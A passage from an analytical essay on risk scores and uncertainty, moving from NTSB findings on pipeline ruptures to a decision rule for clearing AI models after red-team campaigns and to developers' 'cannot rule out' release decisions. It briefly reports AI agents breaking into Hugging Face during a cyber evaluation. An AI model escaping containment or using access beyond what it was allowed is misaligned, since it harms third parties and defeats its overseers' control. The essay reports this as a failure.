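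The operator had inspected the pipe in 2004 with a magnetic tool that finds corrosion but can't reliably detect cracks running along the pipe. It chose the tool based on its risk analysis, which gave the neighbouring segments very low scores for both external corrosion and stress corrosion cracking. The pipe's type of coating had the highest risk weighting for this kind of cracking, but the operator's pipelines in that part of Florida had no history of failures from it. According to the NTSB, if the operator had recognised the threat, a high-pressure test would have been appropriate and might have found the defect.

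This is a documented link from a low risk score to an unsuitable inspection and a missed crack. The NTSB does not claim that an error bar on the score would have prevented the rupture. But the operator treated a record without failures as a reason for a very low score, and even 30 years without a failure would leave a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of one every ten years.

The evidence from a much deadlier accident is less clear. In September 2010, a pipeline owned by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) ruptured in San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the US transport secretary, the NTSB blamed a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that failed to find or remove it.

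The NTSB also found that PG&E's weights for different threats did not match the company's own record of leaks and failures. According to a summary by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the weights were close to industry averages but significantly understated external corrosion and defects in design and materials, and overstated ground movement and damage by third parties.

PG&E denied that this had contributed to the accident. In testimony to California's regulator, *Integrity Management* (2012), it said the segment was already in the highest-ranked half of its pipelines, which it had to assess first. The ranking determined only when PG&E assessed a segment. The assessment method depended on the threats the company identified in a separate step. PG&E's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, and the company chose a method that detects external corrosion but can't find a flawed weld.

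PG&E's account needs some caution because the company was defending itself against alleged violations. The NTSB listed PG&E's failure to consider known weld cracks in its risk assessment among the faults of the whole programme. But neither source shows that better weights would have led to a different inspection of this segment. The accident shows that a high rank offers little protection if the inspector looks for the wrong defect.

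The 2015 study also warns of errors that it does not tie to a particular accident. One operator ranked stretches of pipeline by their length-weighted average risk. The stretches averaged 3,551 feet (1,082 metres), and the segments within them averaged 47 feet (14 metres). If a segment of average length scored 100 and the rest of an average stretch scored 10, the stretch would score only 11.2, so the dangerous segment would hardly affect the ranking. Using the same weights everywhere could similarly hide a segment that crosses an earthquake fault.

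No one knows how often such errors lead to accidents. Operators did not have to say in their incident reports which type of risk model they had used, so the NTSB couldn't determine whether the four permitted types made pipelines equally safe. In a 2018 notice, PHMSA said that it and the NTSB had found general weaknesses in operators' risk models.

The NTSB's own study concludes that, in populated and other high-consequence areas, pipelines within a single state had a 27% higher incident rate from 2010 to 2013 than those that cross state borders. This correctly describes those four years, but the comparison needs an interval because it is based on only 27 incidents on 11,690 miles of the first group and 15 on 8,262 miles of the second. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the underlying rates runs from about 0.7 to 2.4, with a p-value of about 0.45.

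The figure may not have changed any decision. The NTSB also recommended more use of internal inspection tools, especially on pipelines within a single state, but it had other evidence for this. Operators had used the tools on 68% of the mileage they assessed on those pipelines, compared with 96% on pipelines that cross state lines.

### When to clear an item

A ranking can determine which ten items to inspect, but it can't determine whether ten inspections are enough or whether a model is safe to release. For that, someone has to compare the cost of a miss (clearing a dangerous item) with the cost of a false alarm (holding back a safe one). The expected costs of the two decisions are

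clearing: probability of danger × cost of a miss,

holding back: probability of safety × cost of a false alarm.

Clearing is better only if its expected cost is lower. If L is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, this gives the rule that Kaur derives: clear the item only if

odds of danger × L < 1.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the odds that a model is dangerous must be below 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%, to justify clearing it. Suppose the odds start even, and a team tests the model with independent campaigns like the one Kaur imagines, which succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine.

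| Failed campaigns | Odds of danger | Odds × 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 100 | Hold back |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 11 | Hold back |
| 2 | 1 to 81 | 1.2 | Hold back |
| 3 | 1 to 729 | 0.14 | Clear |

A significance test at the 5% level would clear the model after two failed campaigns, because a dangerous model would withstand both only 1% of the time. The decision rule requires a third failed campaign because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. If the odds of danger had started at 1 to 4, two would have been enough, since the product would be 0.31. If the odds had started even and a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would require four.

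Ignoring the uncertainty in the 90% detection rate makes the decision look safer than it is. If the rate comes from 27 successes in 30 campaigns, as in the earlier example of a positive control, its lower limit is 76%. At that rate, the product after three failed campaigns would be 1.9, and the team should hold the model back. Using the lower limit is deliberately cautious. If the team instead averages over all plausible detection rates, starting from a uniform prior, the product is 0.46. The model still passes, but by a much smaller margin than with the table's 0.14.

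The rule also assumes only two options, clearing the model or holding it back. Suppose the model could also be released with safeguards that would prevent 95% of the harm from a dangerous model. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and using the safeguards as a loss of 0.1, the expected loss after two failed campaigns is about 1.2 for clearing the model without safeguards, 1.0 for holding it back and 0.16 for releasing it with safeguards. Releasing it with safeguards is by far the best option, provided they work that well.

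### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have sometimes added safeguards before they knew whether a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability as a precaution.

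On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy. Reuters reported that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began a limited release with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities.

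The August statement means only that OpenAI lacked the evidence to claim that Astra was below the threshold. If releasing a model above the threshold would be 100 times as harmful as holding back one below it, a 2% chance that Astra was above the threshold would be enough to justify holding it back. Astra was later designated as above the threshold, but the decision would have been just as reasonable if the model had turned out to be below it.

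"Cannot rule out" is a vague way to report a risk, because it's equally true at a 2% chance and a 60% chance. If a developer published even a rough range of probabilities, others could check its decision against their own view of the consequences.

Anthropic judged the evidence differently in a June 2026 system card. It said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. Underpowered tests are more likely to cause errors in this kind of conclusion, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Under a policy that requires safeguards until the developer can rule out the danger, they lead to unnecessary safeguards instead.

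For AI, the harm from omitted uncertainty is still mostly a prediction. No public investigation appears to have traced harm from an AI model to a missing uncertainty interval or a misread ranking. AI models have caused real damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, but that incident was a failure to contain the agents.

### What caution costs

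Treating a miss as much worse than a false alarm leads to many false alarms. If a developer holds back every model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, it will hold back, on average, 49 safe models for each dangerous one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, holding them all back still does less harm than releasing them all, because 49 false alarms do less harm than one miss. But staff who see 49 false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, and much of the harm from holding back the safe models falls on their users.

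Some of those users are defenders who could use cyber capability to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem, since it said it planned to widen access to Astra and relax some cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Delays can also be expensive for the developer. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, although the Hugging Face break-in had also raised concerns about its controls.

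PG&E's testimony cites a warning to pipeline operators against assuming the worst wherever data are missing, because this can divert inspections from a greater threat to one that only looks serious. PG&E had an interest in defending its own less cautious assumptions, but the point holds whenever inspections are limited, since operators may then inspect pipelines with missing records instead of one with known, serious corrosion.

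Competition can also reduce the benefit of holding a model back. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model and 80% of the harm would happen anyway, releasing the first model adds only the other 20%. The cost ratio then falls from 100 to 20, and the developer can release the model at up to almost a 5% chance of danger instead of 1%. But if every developer reasons this way, each will accept more risk because it expects the others to do the same.
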